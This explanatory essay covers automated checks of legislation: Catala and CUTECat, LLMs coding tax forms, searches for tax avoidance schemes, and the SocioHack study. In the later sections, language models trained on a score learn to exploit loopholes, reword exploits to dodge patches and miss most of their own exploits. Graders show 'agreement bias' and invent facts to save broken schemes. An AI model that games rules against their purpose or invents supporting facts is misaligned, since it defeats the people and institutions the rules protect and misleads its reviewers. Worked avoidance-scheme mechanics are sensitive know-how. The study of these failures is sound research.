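| 1 | No | No | None | 10%, or $70 |
| 2 | No | Yes | Listed | 0%, or $0 |
| 3 | Yes | No | Own home | 5%, or $35 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Both | Conflict |

The tool begins with an arbitrary let and records each condition that the program tests, here "not the owner's home" and "not listed". It then reverses the last condition and passes the new set to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. The solver returns a listed building that isn't the owner's home, which becomes the second run. The tool has now tried both outcomes of the last condition, so it reverses the earlier one, which gives the third run. Reversing "not listed" again produces the fourth, and no untried path remains.

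A lawyer can then examine a concrete case in which an owner lets her own home, in a listed building, for a week at $700. The tool can't determine whether she owes $35 or nothing. Courts' principles for resolving conflicting laws don't help much either, because the council passed both exceptions together and neither is more specific than the other. The council has to choose between the exceptions. If it wants to exempt all listed buildings, the drafter can add "including the owner's own home" to the listed-building exception and state that it takes priority.

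The same search finds gaps. If the base rule covered only flats, a landlord's ordinary house would fall under neither the base rule nor an exception, and the program would return an empty value. CUTECat could have found Estonia's missing casino tax rate this way if someone had translated the list of taxable amounts along with the list of rates.

### CUTECat and French housing benefits

A person can check four combinations by hand, but 20 yes-or-no conditions allow more than a million. CUTECat tests one case for each path through the program instead of every possible household. Where a rule depends on an amount, the solver selects one. To test incomes above a $10,000 limit, it might return $10,000.01, which is correct but awkward for a lawyer who has to repeat the calculation. The tool therefore looks first for a multiple of 100 that follows the same path, then a multiple of ten, then a whole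 number.

The largest test used the Catala version of the French rules on housing benefits for tenants, which is 19,655 lines long, including the legal text. CUTECat generated 186,390 test cases in under seven hours of processor time on a desktop computer.

It found one conflict. France has separate rules for tenants who share a flat and tenants who rent a single bedroom, and both apply to people who share a bedroom with roommates. Merigoux had already found the conflict by hand while writing the program. The public authorities thought the case unlikely and never decided which rule should prevail.

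The 186,390 cases revealed only one conflict, which was already known, but this was established law that programmers had studied closely. To test the tool on new mistakes, Goutagny and colleagues made 20 faulty versions of the program by removing exceptions, duplicating them or reversing conditions. CUTECat found all 20 faults, in 0.55 seconds on average. They were exactly the kinds of fault it looks for, so the result doesn't show how well it would find others. At that speed, a drafting office could run such a check after every amendment.

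Lawyers still have to help, because some of the cases described households that can't exist, such as one in an overseas territory and in housing zone 3, when all those territories appear to be in zone 2. The tool also only partly supports dates. It handles a number of days more easily than calendar months, so a levy on lets of "less than a month" would be harder to check than one on lets of fewer than 30 days.

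### Language models as translators

Specialists wrote the French program by hand. If language models could do the translation, an office might be able to afford it for ordinary bills.

*Law And Order*, the study in which GPT-6 worked out tax returns from written instructions, also had models turn US tax forms into programs. A form divides a calculation into cells, each with an official instruction, and the model writes a small function for each cell. The system runs these functions on sample returns, compares every cell with the expected value, and has the model rewrite the function for any cell that is wrong. The researchers then freeze the program and test it on returns that accountants wrote and that were not used to develop it.

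With GPT-6, the finished program got all the unseen returns right. The same model got 66 per cent entirely right when it filled in returns directly with access to web search. Cell-by-cell repair accounts for only a small part of that gain, because GPT-6's first version of the program already scored 95 per cent on returns for 2025. Claude Opus 5.5's first version scored 53 per cent. Cell-by-cell repair raised this to 85 per cent, and an ordinary debugging method reached 95 per cent.

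A program with a perfect score can still contain errors, since the test returns exercised only about 73 per cent of the program's branches. For a stricter check, the researchers took 50 cells that Opus had written and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to prove that each matched a reference version for every possible input. It succeeded for 43. Of the other seven, six contained mistakes by Opus. The last failed because of an error in the reference version, which gave some widowed taxpayers $400,000 where the instructions specified $200,000.

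A new levy has no sample returns to test against, and the right answer for an unusual case may be unknown. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses metamorphic tests, which compare the results for similar taxpayers. For example, a blind taxpayer should never owe more than an otherwise identical taxpayer who can see. In this system, one AI agent converts the tax rules into structured data, others write and review the code, and another looks for test failures, which the coding agents must fix.

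Simple comparisons miss some errors. In the researchers' example, a single person with a taxable income of $20,000 owes 10 per cent on the first $11,600 and 12 per cent on the rest, or $2,168. A faulty program that charges 12 per cent on everything gives $2,400, but it still passes the test that a higher income never means a lower tax. The system therefore also compares how quickly the tax rises at different incomes, which would reveal that the program's rate does not change at $11,600.

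The tax on retirement payouts was the hardest of the six tasks. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues ran each version of the system ten times. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, the worst run passed 45 per cent of the test cases when the system used no metamorphic tests, 55 per cent when it used simple comparisons and 69 per cent when it used the tests of how quickly the tax rises. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that last version passed 93 per cent in its worst run. Both models are well out of date. The researchers wrote the program that produced the expected answers, and they acknowledge that it may contain bugs.

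A metamorphic test could also expose a fault in the levy itself. A councillor might expect that adding a night to a let never reduces the levy. But the levy drops to nothing at 30 nights, so a program that follows the text correctly would fail a test of that expectation.

### Limits of formal checks

Formal checks suit rules that compute something. Merigoux and colleagues designed Catala for areas such as tax, benefits and pensions, where officials seldom have to judge whether a case fits a category. A program would have almost nothing to calculate for a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Even a program for the levy relies on someone else to decide whether something is a "dwelling". It will calculate the levy on a houseboat correctly under either answer, but it won't warn anyone that the answer is in doubt. A reading test is better at finding that kind of problem.

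Translating the draft into code also involves interpreting it. A program needs a number of days, so whoever writes it has to decide whether the levy's "period" means the contract or the actual stay. Catala makes some of these choices hard to overlook because it stores a duration as a number of days, so a programmer who translates "two years" must specify how to count them. Formalisation succeeds if a lawyer notices the choice and takes it back to the council. But a programmer or a language model may choose without noticing, and every later check will then test only that reading. *Law And Order* avoids much of this difficulty by starting from tax forms, whose instructions have already settled many questions that a statute leaves open.

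One possible safeguard is to have two people or models independently translate the draft into programs, then use a solver to find a case where the programs give different results. The solver might find the case of a guest who signs for 35 days and leaves after ten. If both translators had assumed that the length of the contract counts, rather than the actual stay, the solver would find no difference.

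A consistent text can still have loopholes. Suppose the council gives the listed-building exception priority and defines "period" as the length of the contract. Readers now agree about the 35-day guest, and every short let has exactly one rate, but a 30-day contract for a week-long stay still avoids the levy. CUTECat might generate such a contract as a test case and correctly report that no levy is due. The tool can't flag this result as a failure because nothing in the program represents the levy's purpose. However, researchers can also use formal models to search for profitable schemes.

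## Searching tax law for avoidance schemes

A program that searches for loopholes needs a measure of whether a scheme works, and in tax law the amount of money the taxpayer keeps is a reasonable first choice. For the example levy, the program can calculate what a landlord keeps under the ordinary arrangement and under each alternative, then list the alternatives that leave her with more money.

Researchers have studied automatic searches for loopholes mostly in tax law. *Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) points out that tax rules end in a concrete number, the money owed to the government. Past schemes are also unusually well documented. The IRS, the US tax agency, publishes a list of schemes that taxpayers must report if they use them, and court judgments describe others. Researchers can therefore check whether a search finds schemes that people have used.

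Tax agencies look for suspicious patterns in tax returns, but they can find a scheme this way only after enough people have used it, often years later. A search of the tax rules can start before anyone has used the scheme. It also needs only published text, whereas confidentiality laws prevent most researchers from seeing tax returns.

### Evolving schemes and audits together

An early system called STEALTH simulated the contest between tax advisers and auditors. *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an American tax shelter called BOSS. Auditors learned to detect it, but their new checks missed its successor, "Son of BOSS".

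The researchers tested STEALTH on a known scheme called iBOB, which depends on an asset's "basis", roughly what the owner paid for it. The taxable gain on a sale is the price minus the basis. In their example, Mr Jones owns nearly all of a chain of partnerships, the last of which owns a hotel. His share of the hotel is worth $198 and his share of the basis is $119, so selling the hotel would give him a taxable gain of $79. Before the sale, a family trust that he also controls buys the stake in the hotel's partnership with a $198 promissory note that it does not intend to honour. A tax election then lets the trust raise its share of the basis to $198, so the sale produces no taxable gain for Mr Jones.

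STEALTH starts with 100 random sequences of transactions and 100 random audit score sheets. Each sheet divides a fixed number of suspicion points among types of event, such as a sale between two linked owners. If $d$ is the deductible loss a scheme creates and $s$ is its audit score, which stands for the chance of an audit, then

$$\text{scheme's fitness} = d(1-s), \qquad \text{score sheet's fitness} = -d(1-s).$$

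A scheme that produces a $100 loss with an audit score of 0.25 scores 75, less than one that produces an $80 loss no auditor would notice. In each round, the program tests every candidate against half of the candidates on the other side, keeps the better ones, and recombines and alters them at random.

The program found the iBOB scheme in 34 of 100 runs when no line on the score sheets could detect it, and the scheme then spread through the population. When the sheets had a line for it, avoidance was never profitable. In a third experiment, Hemberg and colleagues forced every sheet to ignore one type of event, to imitate an agency with limited staff. The schemes and the score sheets then kept changing in response to each other without settling. New schemes spread quickly, and the audits caught up slowly.

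The experiment used five taxpayers and partnerships, a few assets and a very simplified tax law. The researchers had also written the list of possible transactions with iBOB in mind. STEALTH adjusts audits, not the law, so it is less useful to a drafter than to a tax inspector. But the experiment showed that a program could assemble a scheme from individually ordinary transactions without examples to copy.

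### Equal plans should pay equal tax

In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (2025), Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles looked for faults in the law itself. Their program plans how an American company that owns a technology patent could set up subsidiaries abroad.

At each point in a plan, the program stores a state, which is a list of facts about where each company is based and managed, which company is its parent, and who owns the patent or has a license to use it. Three actions can change these facts: creating a subsidiary, licensing the patent and transferring it. The program allows only one transfer, so that a plan can't keep moving the patent between the same companies.

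Rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, determine which actions are legal and which tax reductions apply. One set of conditions, lightly simplified, picks out a holding company that is based in Ireland but managed from elsewhere:

`based(Company, ireland), not(managed(Company, ireland)), companyType(Company, holding)`

Each rule has a label naming its legal source, so the researchers can identify and count the laws a plan relied on. If several reductions apply to a payment, the program applies the largest.

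The model fixes the company's sales at $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland. Bermuda is available too, but only as a tax haven. The owner of the patent can charge a licensee 90 per cent of its revenue. The utility of a plan $\gamma$ is

$$u(\gamma) = p(\gamma) - \phi(\gamma),$$

where $p$ is the group's profit after tax and $\phi$ is the cost of setting up the companies.

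To search, the program repeatedly chooses an unfinished plan and extends it by one action. It gives more weight to short plans at first, then gradually gives more to profitable ones. The choice stays partly random because Fratrič and colleagues wanted average plans as well as very good ones.

The researchers then kept only the plans that sell in all four countries. These plans are economically equal because each brings in $1.13 billion, so an ideal tax system would leave the company with about the same profit under any of them. Ranked by utility, they should form a nearly flat line, but the actual line fell in sharp steps that divided the plans into four groups. A step means that some plans leave the company with more profit than others only because of their legal structure, so the researchers treat it as a sign of a loophole.

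The idea works on the example levy. If a guest pays $700 for a week, the landlord keeps $630 under a seven-day contract and $700 under a 30-day contract with free early departure. The guest, flat, stay and rent are the same in both cases, so the $70 difference points to the contract as the cause.

Someone still has to decide which plans count as equal, and that decision builds the rule's purpose into the program. Suppose the council has exempted listed buildings to help pay for their upkeep. If the program treats a week in a listed building as equal to a week in any other flat, it will report a deliberate exemption as a loophole.

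### The Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich

Fratrič and colleagues tested their system on the scheme that Ireland knowingly left open for years. Multinational companies used the scheme from roughly 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

In the usual version of the "Double Irish", an American company gave the foreign rights to its patents to the first of two Irish companies, which was managed from Bermuda. Ireland had inherited the British approach, in which a company's place of management can determine where it is taxed, so it treated this company as foreign. The United States treated the company as Irish because it was registered in Ireland. The second Irish company sold the products and paid the first for the use of the patents.

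The "Dutch Sandwich" placed a Dutch company between a company in Ireland and one in Bermuda. Ireland could have taxed a payment sent directly to Bermuda, but European rules protected payments from Ireland to the Netherlands, and Dutch law let the money continue to Bermuda untaxed. American "check-the-box" rules let the parent company treat several of its foreign subsidiaries as one company, so payments between them did not count for US tax purposes.

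In the model, the German subsidiary earns $300 million and pays $270 million of it to the Dutch company, which passes $243 million to the Irish company managed from Bermuda. At an illustrative tax rate of 30 per cent, the payment to the Dutch company cuts the German tax bill from $90 million to $9 million.

The system found the Dutch part of the scheme by counting how often plans used particular tax provisions. Plans in the most profitable group used two Dutch provisions on low-tax places such as Bermuda an average of 2.9 times each, compared with averages of 0.1 to 0.6 in the other three groups.

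The most profitable plans used British-style incorporation more often than the others, but not by enough for counting alone to reveal the Irish part of the scheme. The researchers therefore used a second program, PyGol, to learn logical rules that separate high-profit plans from the rest by who owns, manages and rents what. The scheme is recognisable in the strongest links in those rules. An Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses the patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it to the other companies.

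About 83 per cent of the plans that these rules picked out were high-profit. The paper reports that the rules caught 99.4 per cent of high-profit plans and correctly excluded 67 per cent of the rest. However, its combined accuracy measure, an F1 score of 0.743, is possible only if those two figures are swapped, which would mean the rules missed about a third of the high-profit plans.

The program rediscovered a famous avoidance scheme by combining about a dozen legal sources, which the researchers had chosen with that scheme in mind. The result is still useful evidence, because the loophole arises only when the laws are combined, and a drafter reading them one at a time could easily miss it. It is weak evidence of how often such a search would find an unknown scheme.

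Fratrič and colleagues also prove that a restriction that blocked every avoidance plan but no honest plan would increase social welfare. This follows almost directly from their definitions, and they accept that such a restriction may not exist. They recommend targeting only the most serious schemes, because a broad ban would also catch companies with ordinary reasons for their structure.

### The cost of translating the law

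Fratrič and colleagues said their main obstacle was translating tax law into code. The language models they tried in 2025 did not do it reliably enough, and paying people to do it is expensive. According to *Law And Order*, the IRS spent $16 million and more than two years on Direct File, its own system for filing tax returns.

GPT-6's perfect score on unseen tax returns suggests that this obstacle is shrinking. But GPT-6 was translating tax forms, while avoidance schemes depend on statutes, treaties and court decisions.

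A search also makes translation errors more harmful. When GPT-5.5 programmed the 2024 forms, it made a mistake in the line that calculates a refund, and only 35 per cent of the test returns came out entirely right. If a mistake like that lowers somebody's tax, a search for profitable plans will select it, because nothing in the program distinguishes a bug in its code from a loophole in the law.

### The Shelter Check proposal

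Language models can read the law as it is written, so it doesn't have to be translated first. In 2022, before such models were good enough, Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed software called Shelter Check. A congressional aide would run a tax bill through it before the vote, and the program would look for ways to save tax by combining the new text with existing law. If it found one that worried the drafters, they could change the wording. Tax officials could check draft regulations in the same way, and judges could check draft opinions.

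One example starts with a 1974 IRS ruling on a company that exchanges some of its own shares for shares in a second company. The ruling set the first company's basis in the shares it receives at zero. This looked bad for taxpayers, because a low basis means a large taxable gain when they sell.

The accounting firm PwC later used the 1974 ruling in a tax plan for its clients. American companies had cash in foreign subsidiaries and would owe tax if they brought it home. If a subsidiary used the cash to buy certain American property, including shares, the parent owed tax on an amount measured by the property's basis. PwC's clients had the foreign subsidiary give cash and some of its own shares to a new American subsidiary in return for the new company's shares. They argued that, under the ruling, the new company's shares had a basis of zero, so the taxable amount was also zero. The IRS revoked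 the ruling in 2006.

Someone checking the 1974 draft would have had to connect it with a distant provision that used basis for a different purpose. The US tax code has about 1.7 million words and the regulations another 11 million, so no person can consider every combination. Checking one new text is much easier than searching all existing law. If there are 100,000 existing authorities and each scheme combines just two, a new text adds 100,000 pairs to check, while the existing law contains almost five billion.

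The proposal covers legitimate tax planning as well as schemes that a court would reject under anti-avoidance doctrines, because both cost the government money. Tax lawyers would review whatever the program found. Blair-Stanek and colleagues considered a missed scheme worse than a false alarm, reasoning that tax lawyers are good at judging whether a scheme is plausible but bad at foreseeing new ones.

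### Thirty-six known schemes

Three years later, the same researchers tested how close language models had come in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025). A tax expert reconstructed 36 real American schemes for the paper, 29 of them from the IRS's list. Public sources leave out the details that would let people copy a scheme, so each reconstruction took at least nine hours. Many such experts charge over $1,000 an hour, so the full set would cost more than $300,000 at that rate.

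Each entry contains the relevant legal texts, the background facts, the taxpayer's goals, the steps of the scheme and a legal analysis of why it arguably works. In the first, a foreigner owns an asset with a basis of $100 that is now worth $20. The $80 loss is no use to him because he doesn't pay US tax. He puts the asset in a trust, and an American pays $20 to become its beneficiary. The asset then moves to a second trust, which the tax code treats as hers, and that trust sells it for $20. She gets her $20 back and has an $80 loss to set against her other income.

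For each scheme, the researchers also wrote a replacement step that makes it fail. In the replacement step for this scheme, the foreigner keeps control of the second trust, so the loss never reaches the American's tax return.

One task was to fill in a missing step. The test included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models at the time. At best, they gave an answer with the same meaning as the original for slightly over half of the 144 steps. Giving them one worked example helped more than giving them two.

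For the harder task, two 2024 models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to devise a complete scheme. They received the legal texts, the background and the goals, but none of the steps. An expert graded each scheme from 0 to 3. A scheme earned a 3 if it worked under the texts supplied and made commercial sense, even if it differed from the known scheme. Eleven of o1-preview's 36 schemes and seven of Claude's got the top grade. If the models had been remembering the published schemes, they should have done much better.

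One of o1-preview's successful schemes was apparently new. In it, an investment fund makes two offsetting bets and assigns the taxpayer most of the loss from one and little of the gain from the other. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier description of the scheme.

A scheme that receives a top grade may still fail a legal challenge. In an article excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*, the researchers describe this one as "probably a loser in court". They still call it a wake-up call, and a drafter would benefit from knowing about it, since the government can spend years in litigation before a scheme fails.

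### Models that approve broken schemes

An automatic search produces far more ideas than experts can read, so the bad ones have to be filtered out first, and the models did this poorly. Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked the models whether each scheme was "viable", meaning it had enough legal basis for a taxpayer who disclosed it to avoid penalties. They asked the same about the broken versions, none of which a tax expert would have accepted. In a separate test, the models graded complete schemes that other models had written.

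| Model | Real schemes called viable | Broken schemes called viable | Correlation with the expert's grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 | 0.48 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that a model ranked the schemes exactly as the expert did, and 0 would mean no relation. Claude never gave the lowest grade, and it graded half of the schemes higher than the expert did. The researchers call this tendency to approve "agreement bias". Llama 3.3, an older type of model that doesn't reason step by step before answering, did worse and called 31 of the 36 broken schemes viable.

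The models did better when asked whether a scheme was "correct", meaning that it would hold up in court. All three in the table rejected every broken scheme, but the method guaranteed that result. At first the models kept inventing facts that would rescue a broken scheme, so the researchers reworded the broken steps until no model in the table called any of the schemes correct. The viability question used the same reworded schemes, so the models judged a third or more of them viable even after the researchers had ruled out the invented facts.

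How much agreement bias matters depends on how rare good schemes are. Suppose that 1 per cent of the ideas in a search would work, and that o3 accepts 97 per cent of those and 33 per cent of the rest, as in the table. The share of accepted ideas that work is then

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.97}{0.01 \times 0.97 + 0.99 \times 0.33} \approx 0.03.$$

Out of 1,000 ideas, o3 would pass about 340 to the lawyers, and roughly ten of those would work. If each took an hour to review at $1,000 an hour, reviewing them would cost about $340,000. That might be cheap for a major tax act, but not for a routine regulation. If 31 per cent of the 1,000 ideas worked, the same share as for o1-preview's schemes, more than half of those o3 accepted would work. But o1-preview had a large advantage because the researchers had already picked out the relevant laws.

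### Newer models and the separate check

The models in these tests are now well out of date. Current models may judge schemes much better, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the tests on them. The closest later evidence comes from *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026), which tested six models on tax cases with contradictory facts, such as one stating that a married couple filed both jointly and separately.

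On ordinary cases, four of the models came within 10 per cent of the right tax about nine times in ten or better. On the contradictory cases, these four returned the answer to the original case 63 to 76 per cent of the time, although the instructions allowed them to answer that the tax couldn't be determined. When Sadowski and Chudziak asked the same models to check the facts without calculating anything, the models identified 75 to 83 per cent of the contradictions.

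Finding a contradiction between two sentences is much easier than judging a tax shelter, so those percentages don't carry over, but the method might. A reviewer could ask a model to list every fact a scheme needs, and then ask separately whether the background states each one, instead of asking whether the scheme is viable. These checks would target the invented facts that made broken schemes look sound.

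### From known schemes to a pending bill

To use Shelter Check as its designers intended, a drafting office would need a program that finds the relevant laws itself. In the experiments, the models were given the right provisions, often cut down from hundreds of pages to the relevant passages. Someone checking the 1974 ruling would have had no reason to select the provision that PwC later used.

The best test would use a tax act passed after a model's training ended, so that the model could not have read about the schemes people built on it. The program would get the bill and the existing law, but no hints. Tax lawyers would grade suggestions from the program and from human advisers without knowing which were which, and the researchers could later compare both sets with the schemes that reached the courts or the IRS's list. Two of the 36 schemes exploit flaws in the 2017 tax act, so a single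 large bill can provide some real schemes for the program to find.

Even a program that had read every law would miss some schemes. The black liquor credit was valuable because paper mills already burned a fuel that fitted the definition, a fact that is not in the tax code. The experimenters supplied such facts as "background". For a new bill, someone would have to describe the industries it affects, or the program would have to investigate them itself.

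## Training AI models to exploit simulated rules

Researchers in the tax experiments searched for avoidance schemes, but an AI system can also find one without being asked if its developers train it on a score that a loophole happens to raise. Suppose a company trains a system to manage holiday flats and rewards it for each landlord's after-tax income. A system that tries many kinds of contract will eventually offer a week-long guest the 30-day contract that avoids the example levy. This raises the score, so training makes the system more likely to offer such contracts again.

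In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues tested whether language models learn to exploit rules. They built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems, and trained models to earn points in them.

### The 72 rule systems

The researchers took 32 of the systems from real regulations, including rules on insider share dealing, drug patents, airline tickets, US government purchasing and the salary cap in professional basketball. They removed the amendments that had later closed loopholes in these rules and used them to check the models' exploits. If a model exploited the old rules in a way that a real amendment was written to stop, it had rediscovered a real loophole.

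Another 20 systems are synthetic. The researchers listed ten types of loophole, such as a threshold that people stay just below, or a regulator who sees only the paperwork. They wrote one example by hand and had GPT-5.1 generate others, each with a planted loophole. Human annotators checked these. The last 20 systems are fictional versions of the synthetic ones. GPT-5.1 moved them to settings such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance but kept the points and mechanics the same.

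In each system, the model reads a description of the situation, its own role, the task, the list of points and the constraints in force. It doesn't see the answer key or the rules that determine each action's outcome. The instructions tell it to score highly and don't mention loopholes. It replies with a plan in ordinary prose.

### From plan to score to patch

A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, plays the part of society. It reads the plan, decides which of a fixed list of actions the plan triggers, and estimates the results. In a separate step it adds up the points. For a plan $a$ and the patches $P_t$ in force in round $t$, the reward is, in simplified notation,

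$$R(a \mid P_t) = G(a \mid P_t) - \lambda\, L(a \mid P_t).$$

$G$ is the total for good outcomes and $L$ the total for bad ones. The weight $\lambda$ is normally 1, and the researchers varied it to make penalties lighter or heavier. In a social media system, a post earns one point per 1,000 views and 20 for reaching its audience. It loses 10 if the platform removes it and 100 if the platform suspends the account. A post that reaches its audience and gets 150,000 views before the platform removes it earns $150 + 20 - 10 = 160$ points. The formula has no term for the purpose of the platform's rules.

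The model writes six plans per round for ten rounds. The training algorithm compares each plan's reward with the average for its round,

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} R_j,$$

and adjusts the model to make plans with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. When a plan exploits the rules, Gemini writes a patch against it, and the patch joins the constraints that the model reads in the next round. The model is then in the position of a landlord whose city amends the levy after every new trick.

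### What training added

The researchers compared training with three methods that left the model unchanged, each limited to 60 plans per system. The table gives the percentage of known patches whose loophole each method found.

| Method | Real rules | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated attempts as patches accumulate | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
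| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Training | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

On the real rules, the trained model found the most loopholes, and 90.85 per cent of its exploits matched a historical patch. The percentages are consistent with each real system having ten patches, as the airline system does. If so, the trained model found 196 of 320 loopholes and the best untrained method found 172. Training therefore added 24 loopholes, and most of the result came from what the model could already do.

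Among the systems with planted loopholes, training came a close second on the synthetic ones and scored more than eight points below making independent attempts on the fictional ones. According to the researchers, this is because a planted system has one concentrated weakness, so a search has little left to find afterwards, whereas real regulations have several weaknesses that interact. This seems plausible, and it suggests that training is most useful for the kind of rules that drafters actually write.

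A transfer test gives better evidence that the model learned something general. The researchers trained it only on the real rules, then tested it on the planted systems. The best version scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained directly on those systems. Picking the best of several versions inflates the margin, but training on drug patents and air fares evidently helped with rules the model had not seen.

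Four other open-weight models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, found 46 to 52 per cent of the real loopholes after the same training. The original model, Qwen3-30B, found slightly more without any training, so the choice of model may matter at least as much as the training. All five are small by current standards. The researchers did not test the strongest commercial models, which would probably find more.

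Raising the penalty $\lambda$, which ranged from 0 to 20, delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed how many the model eventually found. A penalty deters only conduct that triggers it. For example, doubling the city's fine for not paying the levy wouldn't affect a landlord with a 30-day contract, because she doesn't owe the levy.

### Shallow and deep patches

The model kept finding new loopholes as earlier ones were patched. The researchers extended training to 100 rounds on five of the real systems. The model found 64 distinct loopholes in the drug-patent system, which accumulated 58 patches, and 65 in the airline system, which accumulated 54. Many patches prohibited the wording of an exploit but not its mechanism, so the model reworded the same exploit to comply with the patch.

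In the levy example, suppose the council responds to the 30-day contract with a patch: "A contract that allows the guest to leave early without charge counts as a let for the days stayed." Landlords start charging $1 for early departure. The council sets a minimum charge of half the remaining rent, and landlords collect it but give the guest a "loyalty discount" of the same amount. Both patches are shallow because they address only the last contract the council saw, and the parties can still write down one length of stay and carry out another. A deep patch would base the levy on the nights the guest actually stays, so none of the three contracts would avoid it.

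Even a deep patch blocks only one mechanism, so landlords could still relabel rent as a cleaning fee. The patch can also affect honest landlords whose guests have to leave early.

The patches in the experiment made exploiting the rules less profitable in four of the five long runs, where the best score came early and later scores were lower. In the final round, none of the six plans passed the study's checks in four of the systems, and one passed in the fifth. Loopholes kept turning up over the 100 rounds, but many were worth less.

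The researchers also tried to measure how hard the loopholes were to close. Gemini estimated how many separate patches each one would need, and the estimates were about the same for loopholes found by training as for those found by combining and altering plans. A second test applied a shared list of patches, which grew over five rounds, to the loopholes from every method, and those from training survived markedly longer. But Gemini wrote the patches, so the results reflect how one fairly cheap model repairs rules. An experienced drafter who asked what made an exploit profitable might have needed far fewer patches.

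Broad standards look more attractive if patches can't keep up. Drawing on SocioHack, the LessWrong essay *can we rely on law* argues that standards are best suited to rare cases, a view Kaplow shares. If AI lets thousands of people each produce a plausible workaround, a court has to consider every one on its merits while the conduct continues. The essay therefore recommends combining purposive definitions with faster redrafting and specialised bodies to hear disputes. Its point about volume is a good one, because cheap legal advice could bring many disputes to areas where people rarely hired lawyers before.

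### Why the model missed its own exploits

The researchers asked the trained model whether its own plans were exploitative. On average it flagged 37 per cent of the loopholes it had found, though the rate varied widely between subjects. It reliably flagged plans that openly raised a legal or ethical problem, but tended to miss those that depended on an unclear procedure or on how several institutions' rules work together.

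Those plans are hard to recognise because each step is allowed. Signing a 30-day contract is legal, and so is letting a guest leave early. The harm appears only when someone compares the combined steps with the levy's purpose, and a reviewer who checks each step against the text has no reason to make that comparison. Other existing safeguards also gave only limited protection in these experiments. A drafting office therefore shouldn't rely on the model that wrote a plan, or a rule, to judge whether the plan defeats the rule's purpose.

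### How much the simulation proves

Gemini ran the simulation, wrote the patches and determined which exploits matched the answer key, so its mistakes could affect every number. The researchers checked two of these tasks against human judgment.

The matching held up well. Two annotators labelled 100 pairs of plans and patches, a third settled their disagreements, and Gemini agreed with the result on 93. Gemini had called half the pairs matches, so chance alone would give about 50 agreements, and the usual measure of agreement beyond chance is

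$$\kappa = \frac{0.93-0.50}{1-0.50} = 0.86,$$

where 1 is perfect. The two annotators had agreed with each other on only 83 pairs.

Broad plans are a bigger worry, because a plan that lists enough tactics will match nearly every patch. In the airline system, a single plan matched nine of the ten historical patches by listing many ways to save money. One was "hidden-city" ticketing, where the traveller books a connecting flight and gets off at the connection because the longer trip is cheaper. The plan also advised travellers to keep such bookings away from their frequent-flyer accounts, which is closer to evasion than to a loophole because it helps only if the airline would object.

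In the other check, both annotators accepted Gemini's interpretation of 34 of the 46 sampled plans in which it recorded an action. Nobody checked whether the consequences it then predicted would occur in the real world, so a plan could score well because Gemini wrongly predicted how an airline or a court would react.

Liu, Mou and colleagues tested whether the model had learned to suit the simulator's scoring instead of exploiting the rules. They showed it 441 pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. They count this as evidence that it had not, but the evidence is weak because training can move a model towards whatever the simulator rewards even if the model can't pick the higher-scoring plan when asked.

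Memory is another possible explanation. The real loopholes are all public, and many may have been described in the model's pretraining data. In the drug-patent system, for example, the loopholes it found prompted patches in the same order as the Hatch-Waxman reforms, followed by patches that Congress has only considered. Memory can't easily explain how the model found the planted loopholes, and scores didn't fall when the researchers replaced familiar institutions with invented ones. Memory also doesn't obviously explain why training beat the other methods on real rules, since all of them used the same model. But training may have made the model better at recalling its pretraining data.

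Tests on current law avoid this problem. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, reports that a group used language models to find a substantial number of weaknesses in German law that, as far as it knew, had not been recorded before. The group published only the ones it thought could be used without serious harm. It also acknowledges that courts block most exploits through interpretation, so a newly found weakness may fail in court. Similarly, SocioHack's exploits that matched no historical patch may include plans that would fail as well as loopholes that regulators haven't noticed. The researchers describe the output as hypotheses for experts to check.

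Another way to reduce dependence on a language model is to put the rules into a program. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulated lawsuits in which each side chose from a fixed set of moves, such as requests for documents, and a rules engine decided which moves were allowed. The agents developed sequences of moves that were procedurally valid but harmful, such as repeated document requests that drove up the opponent's costs. The program can establish that moves comply with its own version of the rules. The finding is less surprising because the training score rewarded raising the opponent's costs, whereas in SocioHack the points came from ordinary goals such as cheap travel.

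### Citizens and lawmakers who respond to each other

SocioHack has only one actor and a patch writer, whereas a real levy affects landlords, guests, neighbours and officials, who all react to one another. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used language models to play people on both sides of a law, but did not train the models.

In the smaller of their two experiments, models played a company, three workers, a judge and a legislator in an isolated town over four simulated months. The company tried to maximise its profit. Each worker tried to maximise a welfare index,

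$$W = 0.15\,s + \frac{0.85}{3}\,(w + h + c),$$

where $s$ is the company's spending on safety, $w$ the hourly wage, $h$ a score that falls as working hours rise, and $c$ the worker's cash, each scaled from 0 to 1. The workers could negotiate, strike or sue. At intervals, the legislator reviewed their cases, especially those the judge could not decide because no law applied, and wrote or changed laws.

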